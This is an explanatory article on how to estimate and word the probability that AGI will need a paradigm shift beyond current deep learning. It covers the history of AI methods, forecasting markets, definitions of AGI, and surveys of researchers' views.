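# Estimating the probability that human-level AI needs a paradigm shift

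## What the question is and why people put a number on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches people at nearly all cognitive work. The most capable AI systems of today all come from one family of methods, deep learning, and researchers disagree about whether that family will lead to AGI or whether somebody must first invent a different kind of method. Two figures mark out the disagreement. When AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, surveyed AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecaster gives 95% to the question that Barnett posted in 2020, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*

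The two figures answer different questions. The AAAI asked whether current methods, scaled up, could reach AGI at all. Barnett asked which methods will produce the first AGI, and "deep learning" is a far wider category than "current approaches". Also, 76% is a share of people, while 95% is a degree of belief. Someone who expects AGI to come from a neural network of a design that nobody has yet invented can agree with both results. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, comes close to that position. He told the news agency AFP that merely scaling up the models behind ChatGPT will not produce human-level AI (Barfield, *Startups and academics clash*, 2025). But according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he allows that the first AGIs may still be deep learning systems.

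### The methods, in the order they appeared

A neural network is a program made of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early example, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. For decades afterwards, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer, describes one such program from the 1970s, which diagnosed bacterial infections. Its builders asked doctors how they recognise these infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, so the program left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

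Deep learning revived the neural network, this time with many layers of units. Training starts with roughly random connection strengths, called weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and changes every weight a little. It repeats this cycle an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning is a variant that uses a reward for good results instead of a known right answer. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won over much of the field in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, which they trained on graphics chips.

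The transformer followed in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with a mechanism called attention, in which the network computes, for every word, how much weight to give each of the other words. During training, it can do this for the whole passage at once. On a standard English-to-German translation test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than two points above the previous best. It also took much less time to train, which probably mattered more in the long run than the score, because developers could now spread the training of one network over many chips.

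Nearly every large language model (LLM) is a very big transformer. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet and the world's digitised books, then train it to follow instructions, partly on people's ratings of its answers. The second stage produced the chatbots of 2022.

Scaling means improving such a system with more computing power, more data or more parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged. It worked well enough that parameter counts climbed into the hundreds of billions. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and believes an age of research has begun again. A 2022 DeepMind paper made a strong version of the case for scaling, arguing that more data, computing power and parameters could yield an agent capable at a large number of tasks. *Position* (2026), which favours agentic systems over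 one ever-larger model, quotes that claim and replies that scaling does help, but with diminishing returns.

Reasoning training came into wide use in 2024. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its working at length, and a program or another model marks the results. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of working that led to good results more likely. Performance can improve with the time a model spends on an answer as well as with the model's size, but the underlying network is still a transformer. Someone who predicted in 2022 that scaling alone would fall short could therefore count reasoning training as the missing idea, and an opponent could see it as a refinement of the same method. To settle the argument, they would have to agree on how big a change must be to count as a paradigm shift.

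### How new is a new paradigm?

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in 1962. In his account, scientists in a mature field share a set of model achievements that determines which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. They work this way until they accumulate results they cannot explain and adopt a rival paradigm. Kuhn thought such a revolution changes even the standards scientists use to compare theories.

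AI forecasters usually use "paradigm shift" to mean only a large change of method, and they treat its size as a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten asks how much of a new paradigm AGI needs, and answers with a family tree of AI methods. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the multi-layer version from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots from 2022 and reasoning models from 2024. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a distant one with the other descendants of the early networks. The forecaster then has to say at which branch the line to AGI splits from the line to current LLMs. LeCun would place the split at or before the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, goes further and expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

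Changing the definition of a paradigm shift can, alone, change one person's estimate a lot. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), the safety researcher gave a 10–20% chance that small variants of the techniques of the day would lead to AGI. He gave 40–50% to a looser condition, that a typical AI researcher of 2019 could read a PhD thesis describing AGI and understand it without too much work. That condition allows completely different algorithms and excludes only deep new theory. His figures predate today's chatbots, so they are weak evidence about the odds now.

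The word "needs" can also mislead. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is a new architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on recurrent networks. Marcus takes this as an admission that scaling will not reach AGI. But the quote does not establish that, because Altman could expect a better architecture and still believe that the current one would reach AGI later or at greater cost. The first AGI might then use a new method even though the old one would have sufficed, so the sufficiency question and the first-system question would have opposite answers.

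### A probability for something that happens once

A 70% chance that the first AGI will use current methods is a credence, or a person's degree of belief. It can't be a frequency, like that of a bent coin that lands heads on 70 tosses in 100, because the first AGI will arrive once or never. One way to interpret a credence is through betting. A person with a credence of 70% should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true. A person's credences must be consistent, so the same person must give 30% to the claim being false, and they should change in response to new evidence.

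People with the same information can still assign very different probabilities to the same outcome. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the study's coauthors estimated how likely an AI agent was to meet its highest bar for success, which depended on how the original researchers would review the agent's paper. All twelve had full details of the software around the agent. Two answered 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60%, and one said 95%.

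A single outcome cannot show which of those twelve reasoned best, since events with a 20% chance do happen. An observer would need a long record of each person's forecasts to check whether about 70% of the claims they gave a 70% chance came true. No such record exists for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that even people who know AI systems well have no track record of predicting AGI in particular.

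Many published figures are also conditional, and removing the condition changes the number. A conditional probability covers only the futures in which some stated event happens, while an unconditional probability covers all possible futures. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AGI by 2100 and, if somebody does, a 70% chance that the first AGI will use current methods. She then gives 56% (0.8 × 0.7) to AGI by 2100 from current methods, 24% to AGI by 2100 from a new method, and 20% to no AGI by then. If asked for the chance that the first AGI will come from a new method, Ana could honestly answer 30%, on the condition that AGI is built by 2100, or 24%, without that condition.

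### Who uses the number

Researchers who work on AI safety want to know whether their results will carry over to human-level AI. For example, a technique for monitoring an LLM by reading its written reasoning would be of little use on a system that doesn't write its reasoning down. In November 2016, when no system resembled today's chatbots, the safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for focusing on the possibility that human-level AI would need no paradigm shift. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that replicates human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Nobody knew how to align such a system, or make it pursue what people want. Christiano argued that waiting would not help much, because the builders of prosaic AGI would by definition discover nothing fundamental that made the problem more approachable.

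Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. He added that safety work on current techniques would probably keep some of its value even if AGI did need a new idea, since the eventual system would probably use many of the same techniques. He also argued that safety research done now matters most if AGI comes soon, and that AGI is more likely to be prosaic in that case. The work should therefore be guided by the probability of prosaic AGI given that AGI comes soon, which is higher than the unconditional probability.

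Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that claims that a problem has no solution are very hard to get right, because they rule out every possible approach, and that firm evidence of infeasibility would give developers a reason to coordinate or change course. MIRI had meanwhile opened a line of research on the same premise as Christiano's. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 MIRI talk, starts from the plausible case that future AGI will have much in common with present-day machine learning. Christiano's argument holds whether the probability is 15% or 90%, and the exact figure matters mainly for how a research field should divide its people between current systems and more general theory.

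People who forecast when AGI will arrive use this probability to weight two scenarios. They can extrapolate from recent progress if current methods suffice, but have to add time for a discovery if they don't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods suffice, and that AGI by 2035 is 50% likely if they do and 20% likely if they don't. The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. Halving the 60% to 30% lowers the result only to 29%. The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two conditional estimates. Astral Codex Ten argues that this gap is small, because if scaling stalled, the leading companies would try proposals that already exist, and they already own the computers to run whatever worked. For readers who expect a new method to take decades to find, the gap is much wider, and the forecast depends mostly on the probability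 that current methods suffice.

The probability matters to funders because the sums are large. Forecasts that AGI is near help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and the energy to run it, as Barfield noted in 2025. Investors are also funding alternatives to LLMs. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, works on world models, which are systems that learn how actions lead to consequences. The design he favours compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions within that summary, whereas an LLM predicts the next word. Transformer reports that other start-ups are pursuing reinforcement learning, and that Google DeepMind, a leading LLM developer, also plans to work on world models. An investor can back such work while thinking it will probably fail, because a small stake in a neglected method with a one-in-ten chance of success may bring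 a large return. The spending also gives people a motive to publish estimates that support it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had made big investments which "have to pay off".

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Large-scale transformers still dominate the field, and the best now carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research themselves. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to AGI. In remarks collected in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there", which is an estimate of progress, not a probability. He expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities.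 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had already arrived, but his definition required only an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

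## Wording the question so that an answer can be checked

The question is already settled under Huang's definition of AGI, because today's methods were enough to build an agent that can create a briefly popular app. Most forecasters mean something harder, though they don't always mean the same thing. A forecast can be checked only if its author specifies how large a change of method counts as a paradigm shift, whether the forecast is about what current methods could do or what people will build first, the cutoff date for "current" methods, and which definition of AGI applies.

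### How large a change counts

In November 2020 a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, invited readers to put probabilities on three possibilities. AGI might come from deep learning with small variations (the post's example was a later GPT model plus reinforcement learning and more scale), it might take one to three more insights "on a similar level to deep learning", or it might take more than three. The possibilities are mutually exclusive, so a reader's probabilities could add up to at most 100%, and to less if the reader thought AGI might never come. Adding one possibility at each end gives a ladder of answers ordered by how much new insight AGI would need.

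| Rung | What separates the first AGI from the methods of a chosen date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale alone | More computing power, data or parameters | A much larger LLM with the same training |
| Small variations | Refinements and new combinations of known techniques | An LLM plus a new use of reinforcement learning |
| One to three large insights | A few ideas as important as deep learning itself | A better way for networks to learn from errors |
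| More than three large insights | A long series of such ideas, still within deep learning | New learning rules, new units and new kinds of memory together |
| Not deep learning | A system that does not rest on many-layered trained networks | A detailed simulation of a human brain |

The middle of the ladder depends on what counts as an insight on the level of deep learning, and one reader of the 2020 post asked what would qualify. The reader put Q-learning, an early method of reinforcement learning, and the original mathematical model of a neuron on that level. Future insights of that size might include a successor to backpropagation, the calculation that determines which way to change each weight. The reader considered a cure for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, a major but smaller advance, and put automated search for better network designs in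 a grey area. Another reader thought deep learning was such a big deal that they were surprised how many people expected to need more ideas of that size, and guessed that those people thought less of deep learning.

The sorting leaves out the transformer, the case forecasters now most need to classify. Those who rank it with deep learning will think large insights are fairly common, while those who rank it lower will think they are rare. Whoever writes the question can avoid this problem by giving a standard of comparison, such as "a change at least as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers".

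The top rung needs its own rule because it concerns the kind of change, while the rungs below it concern the number of insights. The reader who did the sorting listed full brain simulation as one insight on the level of deep learning. It would also not be deep learning, so it fits two rungs unless a rule gives the top one precedence.

Question writers disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. On Manifold, a site where users write questions and bet play money on the answers, *If AI has an okay outcome because of a new paradigm* defines a new paradigm as any that is not deep learning, including those already known. A return to hand-written rules would count as new. *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* offers four options, from "transformers scale the best" to "a paradigm shift is needed", and gives JEPA, the design that LeCun favours, as an example of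 a paradigm shift. But JEPA is a neural network that learns by adjusting its weights, so if it produced the first AGI, that would count as a paradigm shift under the second question and as deep learning under the first. The second question also has AI-generated criteria, which its creator marks as "low weight". They explain how it would resolve YES or NO, although neither is among the options.

### What could work and what will come first

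In October 2015 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program built around deep neural networks, beat the professional Go player Fan Hui 5–0. Until then, Go programs had played only at the level of human amateurs, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*. We know which method first reached professional strength, but not whether the older programs would have reached it on faster computers by, say, 2025, because Go programmers switched to neural networks.

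If a start-up builds AGI with a new design in 2034, everyone will know the answer to the first-system question, but nobody will be able to check the sufficiency question by observing whether LLMs would have reached AGI by 2040.

Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* is a sufficiency question. It resolves YES if there is an architecture that is unambiguously both an LLM and an AGI, and that could be trained and run with all the computing power in the world on the day the market opened. The market resolves only once there is a broad consensus. If people disagree about what counts as an LLM or as AGI, Manifold users vote.

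The word "exists" initially left a loophole. One trader proposed setting a transformer's weights so that, when run in a loop, it would work through every possible computer program a little at a time, including any that are AGIs. The market's creator closed the loophole by requiring useful intelligence, which rules out a system that takes 1,000 years to answer a question. Other traders asked about agents like AutoGPT, in which ordinary code handles memory and control while an LLM makes the plans, and about models that process images and sound as well as text. The rules don't specifically cover either case, so both would probably go to the vote.

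Two traders pointed out a harder problem, that the market can hardly ever resolve NO. One working system would show that a suitable architecture exists, but repeated failures could never rule one out. The creator adds that a YES would probably also come sooner than a NO, which gives some traders a reason to bet on YES regardless of how likely they think it is.

The rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* are much tighter. The first AGI is whichever model resolves a linked market on when AGI will arrive, and if that market runs to 2049 without one, all bets are void. A transformer is any neural network in which attention does more than half the work of passing information between positions in the input. For a hybrid, the judge compares the number of parameters in the relevant layers. For a system of several models, the judge looks at the model that does most of the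 reasoning and planning. If the developers disclose too little, the judge uses their own description of the design, even if it is marketing.

This market can resolve NO, but it covers only one part of what people mean by current methods. Its rules concern how the network passes information around, not how it learns. The market would resolve YES for a transformer that learned by an entirely new procedure, and NO for a network trained the same way as today's LLMs but with a different mechanism in place of attention.

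If the first AGI uses current methods, then current methods were sufficient. The probability of a yes to the first-system question therefore can't exceed the probability of a yes to the sufficiency question, as long as both use the same terms. The two Manifold markets use different terms, so their prices can't be compared directly. The first AGI might be an LLM that took more computing power to train than the whole world had when the sufficiency market opened, and that system would not count towards a YES there. Bets on the transformer market are also void if AGI doesn't arrive in time, so its price is conditional on AGI, while the sufficiency market's price is not.

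### When "current" stops moving

Questions about "current methods" often give no date. When the AAAI asked about scaling up current approaches in 2025, those approaches included reasoning training, which the same words would have excluded in 2022. Because more methods keep coming into use, the probability that current methods suffice should tend to rise even if nobody learns anything surprising, and respondents to a survey that repeats its wording every few years are judging an easier condition each time. Barnett avoided the word "current" by naming deep learning, which suits a question that opened in June 2020 and closes at the end of 2099. But a name can also come to cover more over time. People still say "LLM" for models that process images, operate software and learn partly from rewards.

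Suppose the first AGI is an LLM with reasoning training. A forecaster who in 2020 gave a high probability to AGI from deep learning with small variations deserves the credit, because the LessWrong post's example combined a GPT model, reinforcement learning and scale. A forecaster who had said "scale alone" would have been wrong.

Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* uses a different definition of a paradigm shift. Its creator treats reasoning models as a new paradigm that succeeded next-word prediction, and asks when another advance of that size will arrive. Smarter models and larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) don't count, but a near-infinite context window would, and so would a service that lets programmers run an autonomous agent. By that standard, the field had one paradigm shift in 2024 and has arguably had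 another since, both while still using the transformer. The forecast from 2020 would be wrong under this definition.

Even with a cutoff date, the question could cover all the methods researchers know about or only those in use. LeCun's design already exists in papers and research models, but the leading chatbots don't run on it. If it produced the first AGI, it would count as a current method under a rule based on what researchers knew in 2026, but as a new one under a rule based on what the leading developers were using then. The second rule is more informative for someone deciding whether to do safety research on today's systems.

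### Which AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. Physical skills don't count. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. A system that also got zero for long-term memory storage but full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90%.

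The main Metaculus question on when AGI will arrive takes a different approach. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors it, lists four tests for a single system:

- hold a two-hour conversation, with pictures and sound, without judges who are trying to expose it managing to do so
- assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware
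- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

None of these obviously requires the system to remember what it learned last week. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry, that a model unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself could still pass.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) set a higher bar than both. It asked when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. This covers physical work and makes cost part of the definition. Transformative AI, another common target, is easier to meet in one respect. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that it could come from systems that complement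 people at some tasks without outperforming them at every task.

These differences can reverse a forecaster's answer. Suppose lasting memory needs a new idea and scaling solves everything else. Current methods could then pass the four Metaculus tests, but they could not produce AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, or the machines that can do every task in the AI Impacts definition. If robotics is the hard part instead, current methods could reach 100% on the ten abilities and still fail to build the Ferrari that Metaculus requires. So neither the Metaculus definition nor the Hendrycks definition is stricter in every case. The AI Impacts definition is stricter than both, so a forecaster should be less confident that current methods can meet it.

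Smaller differences in wording matter too. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader objected to using "drop-in remote worker" as the test, because the market's criteria also required the system to learn quickly and from experience. The level of human performance used as the standard also varies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system could beat the median person on all ten of the framework's mental faculties and still fall well short of the 99th percentile on several.

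Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. This rule is sensible for a question about methods, because a definition of AGI that required a particular mechanism would settle part of the answer in advance. They also recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools. An LLM might then pass a memory test using an attached database, and the forecaster would have to decide whether the database was a new method or a small variation.

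Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to test the claim that the generative systems of 2024–2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under three other families, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another scorer might place some of them differently, but the families would still measure different things.

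### Keeping the answers consistent

If claim B is true whenever claim A is true, then B is at least as probable as A, because P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A) and the last term can't be negative. So the looser claim "the first AGI will be deep learning" must get at least as high a probability as the stricter claim "the first AGI will be a small variation on current deep learning".

Ana, the forecaster from the earlier example, gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 70% chance of using current methods. If "current methods" includes small variations, here is one way she might spread those beliefs over the ladder.

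| Rung | Probability | Probability of this rung or a lower one, if AGI arrives by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale alone | 8% | 10% |
| Small variations | 48% | 70% |
| One to three large insights | 14% | 87.5% |
| More than three large insights | 6% | 95% |
| Not deep learning | 4% | 100% |
| No AGI by 2100 | 20% | |

The right-hand column comes from adding up the rungs and dividing by 0.8. Depending on the wording, Ana could hold the same beliefs and honestly say that the chance of reaching AGI without a paradigm shift is 10%, 70%, 87.5% or 95%. Those answers cover about the whole range of published figures.

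People often give inconsistent answers to linked questions. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later. Yet Aguilera Briones cites survey medians of 2047 for every task and 2116 for full automation. One reader of the 2020 LessWrong post worked through four linked questions about AI catastrophe. The reader's intuitive answer to the last was 41%, but the other three answers implied 47.6%, so the reader decided to enter the calculated figure. Another reader gave the better advice to revise all four answers until they were consistent, because the order of the questions was arbitrary.

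The rule applies only to claims under the same condition. A forecaster can give current methods a higher chance of producing the first AGI if AGI arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2100, because the later date leaves more time for new methods.

### From a vague question to a checkable one

The question "Does AGI need a paradigm shift?" leaves all four choices open. A first attempt to specify them might be "If someone builds AGI by the end of 2050, will the first AGI use only methods found in AI systems publicly released by the end of 2026?"

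It helps to test a draft on awkward cases. Reasoning training combines language models with reinforcement learning. Both were in use by 2020, but released language models did not yet learn to reason in this way. If the freeze were moved back to that year, it would be unclear under the draft whether the new combination counts as a new method. LeCun's design would count as current because Meta has released research models of that type, even though no leading assistant depends on it. The wording therefore needs a rule for combinations and a narrower list of systems.

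Whoever writes the question has to define AGI by a test and say who will mark it. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a score above 95% on the definition's ten abilities, which is much easier to check than "human-level". But Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to assess by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time, so two assessors could reach different scores. The market's description already gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, while the paper gives it 57%. A one-point difference could decide the outcome for a system near the threshold.

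The Metaculus question can be resolved by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of its author and two experts. Developers may have a financial stake in the outcome, and Aguilera Briones compares a definition from an interested party to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. A yearly poll could decide instead, as in Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*. A poll follows how people use the word, but forecasters can't know beforehand what definition the voters will adopt, so a small panel with a written definition is easier to predict.

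With these repairs, the question becomes:

One checkable wording is "If an AGI exists by 31 December 2050, will the first one use only current methods?" Here, an AGI is a single AI system, including the tools its developers supply with it, that scores above 95% on the ten abilities in the October 2025 framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. Current methods are the network designs and training methods that general-purpose assistants from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI used on 31 December 2026, including larger versions, refinements and new combinations of these. A new method counts against a YES only if the system would score 95% or less without it. Three AI researchers with no financial stake in any AI developer judge the question, and its author names them and their substitutes at the start. They commission the scoring and decide by majority. If the developers keep the design secret, the panel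 waits two years and then decides on the balance of public evidence. If no AGI exists by the deadline, the question is void.

The panel still has to use judgement, most of all about what counts as a refinement. The question's author can reduce this by attaching a few example rulings, such as that reasoning training would have been a refinement in 2020 but the transformer would not have been one in 2016. The author should also save a dated copy of the text, because versions can differ. Manifold's mirror of the Metaculus question requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a 90% average. The Metaculus text saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* in February 2026 requires only the average, so a system with one very weak subject could pass under that text but not under Manifold's.

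The sufficiency question needs a substitute, since nobody can observe what a method would have achieved if people had kept working on it. The closest checkable version is "By 31 December 2050, will anyone have built an AGI using only current methods, whether or not it was the first?" Unlike the Manifold market on LLMs, this question can resolve NO on a known date. But a NO would not prove that current methods were insufficient, because developers might have abandoned them for something cheaper, much as Go programmers did after AlphaGo.

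## What researchers, forecasters and betting markets have answered

Most published answers come from looser questions than these two. Surveys have usually measured the share of researchers who agree with a statement, and a reader can infer only a wide range of probabilities from that share. Some researchers and forecasting sites have given probabilities, but their questions concern different rungs of the ladder, and several of the figures are years old.

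### Surveys of researchers

In an AAAI survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey was part of a study that a panel of 24 AI researchers carried out between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, for which they also wrote chapters on 17 topics. The panel sent the questionnaire to the association's community, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

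Probably far fewer than 475 people answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to comment on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on AI with a physical body, and 36% those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI chapter that compares AI's public image with its abilities. If the share for the AGI questions was in the same range, the 76% figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. They may also have firmer views about AGI than the people who skipped the topic.

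The survey question covered only scaling, which is the smallest change that might lead to AGI. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" whether they thought AGI would take an LLM plus one modest new training technique or a detailed simulation of the brain. The panel took the result to suggest doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient, but the question did not cover changes beyond scaling. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* changed the claim again, by referring to language models instead of current approaches and to most AI researchers instead of a few hundred volunteers.

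The 76% also can't be turned into a 24% chance that scaling will work. To get a probability, a reader has to decide what "unlikely" means. Suppose it means a credence below one third. The average credence is then lowest if the 76% all privately said 0% and everyone else said exactly one third, which gives 0.24 × 1/3, or 8%. It is highest if the 76% were all just under one third and everyone else was certain that scaling would work, which gives 0.76 × 1/3 + 0.24 × 1, or 49%. A different reading of "unlikely" moves both ends:

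| "Unlikely" means a credence below | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 39% |
| One third | 8% | 49% |
| One half | 12% | 62% |

The median is easier to bound. More than half of the respondents chose one of the two "unlikely" answers, so the median respondent's credence must be below the threshold, whichever threshold is right.

Another of the AAAI's questions suggests that some respondents think human-level AI would need a large change from current methods. Those who answered on reasoning estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, that human-level reasoning would require. According to the AAAI, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. Taken literally, this means most of them expect human-level reasoning to depend heavily on something other than deep learning. But it is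 unclear how to measure half of a system's techniques. An LLM that writes programs and runs them on ordinary software might be half symbolic by number of components and almost entirely neural by computing power. Also, 79% of these respondents called reasoning relevant to their research, so most were commenting on their own specialty.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put a similar statement to a narrower group, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through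 Twitter.

Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement that, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". This is the lowest rung again, but the target is NLP rather than AGI. NLP is only part of what AGI would have to do, which makes the statement easier to accept, but the word "any" means that a respondent who could think of one important exception should disagree.

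The scale had no neutral option, and respondents were told to choose a side if they had even a slight preference, so agreeing roughly meant having a credence above 50%. By the same arithmetic as before, the average credence could have been anywhere from about 9% to 59%.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree. The average guess was 47%, 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses did slightly worse across all the questions than those who were only slightly confident. Even specialists can badly misjudge their own field's views on scaling, so a forecaster who relies on an impression of expert opinion instead of a survey may be wrong by a similar amount.

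The respondents who doubted scaling disagreed about what was missing. About half of all respondents (51%) thought that some important problems would require building strong, expert-designed assumptions into the system before it learns. Since 83% rejected the statement about scaling, at least 32% rejected it without endorsing expert-designed assumptions. Some of them may have expected better learning methods, which would still be deep learning. Of all respondents, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, so many who thought scaling insufficient must have thought the field was heading in the right direction.

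An older survey illustrates how much expert opinion can miss. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) was posted recently, but its respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, around the time of AlexNet. They picked the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster computing hardware 37.3% and large-scale datasets 35.5%, and these three turned out to be the main ingredients of LLMs. Methods that were "currently completely unknown" got 32.5%.

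The answers also depended on which experts were surveyed. Of the respondents recruited through conferences on AGI, 46% picked whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain, but none of those from a group of the most-cited AI researchers did.

More recent surveys have tended to ask about the effects of AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers, in what they believe is the largest such survey. It was published in March 2026, but the responses date from June and July 2024, and the paper covers risks, benefits and worries, not which methods could reach AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because they think these treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. They view the AAAI's approach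 of asking researchers to reflect on their own field more favourably. That approach is less useful to someone who needs a probability, because the AAAI's result is as consistent with an average credence of 8% as with one of 49%.

### Interviews and an expert panel

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning in 2019 and early 2020 and published the results in 2021. Eight worked in machine learning and seven in other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. The target was a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task" because it leaves out physical skill and cost.

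Cremer deliberately did not ask for probabilities. She chose her 25 interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so the number on each side is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. They named 40 limitations of deep learning. They all thought deep learning was useful but disagreed about how many of the limitations were real, how hard they would be to overcome, and whether overcoming them would take a new kind of method.

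The more optimistic interviewees found it plausible that researchers had already made all the foundational discoveries. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", meaning roughly as much calculation as evolution needed to produce intelligence. On this view, existing techniques are sufficient given enough computing power, but people might still reach human-level AI another way first. The more pessimistic interviewees thought that essential insights were missing and that research might need a paradigm shift. Some rejected scaling because they considered it infeasible or inefficient, which is compatible with the optimist's claim. A question that limits the available computing power, as Manifold's market on LLMs does, would distinguish these two views.

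Most interviewees spread their belief over several possible routes to human-level AI and differed in how much weight they gave each one. One of the optimists argued that anyone who gives only a 0.1% chance to success within ten years is far too sure that other people's theories are wrong. Surveys that offer only "agree" and "disagree" don't record these weights, so a researcher who gives a claim a 45% chance and one who gives it 1% both count as disagreeing.

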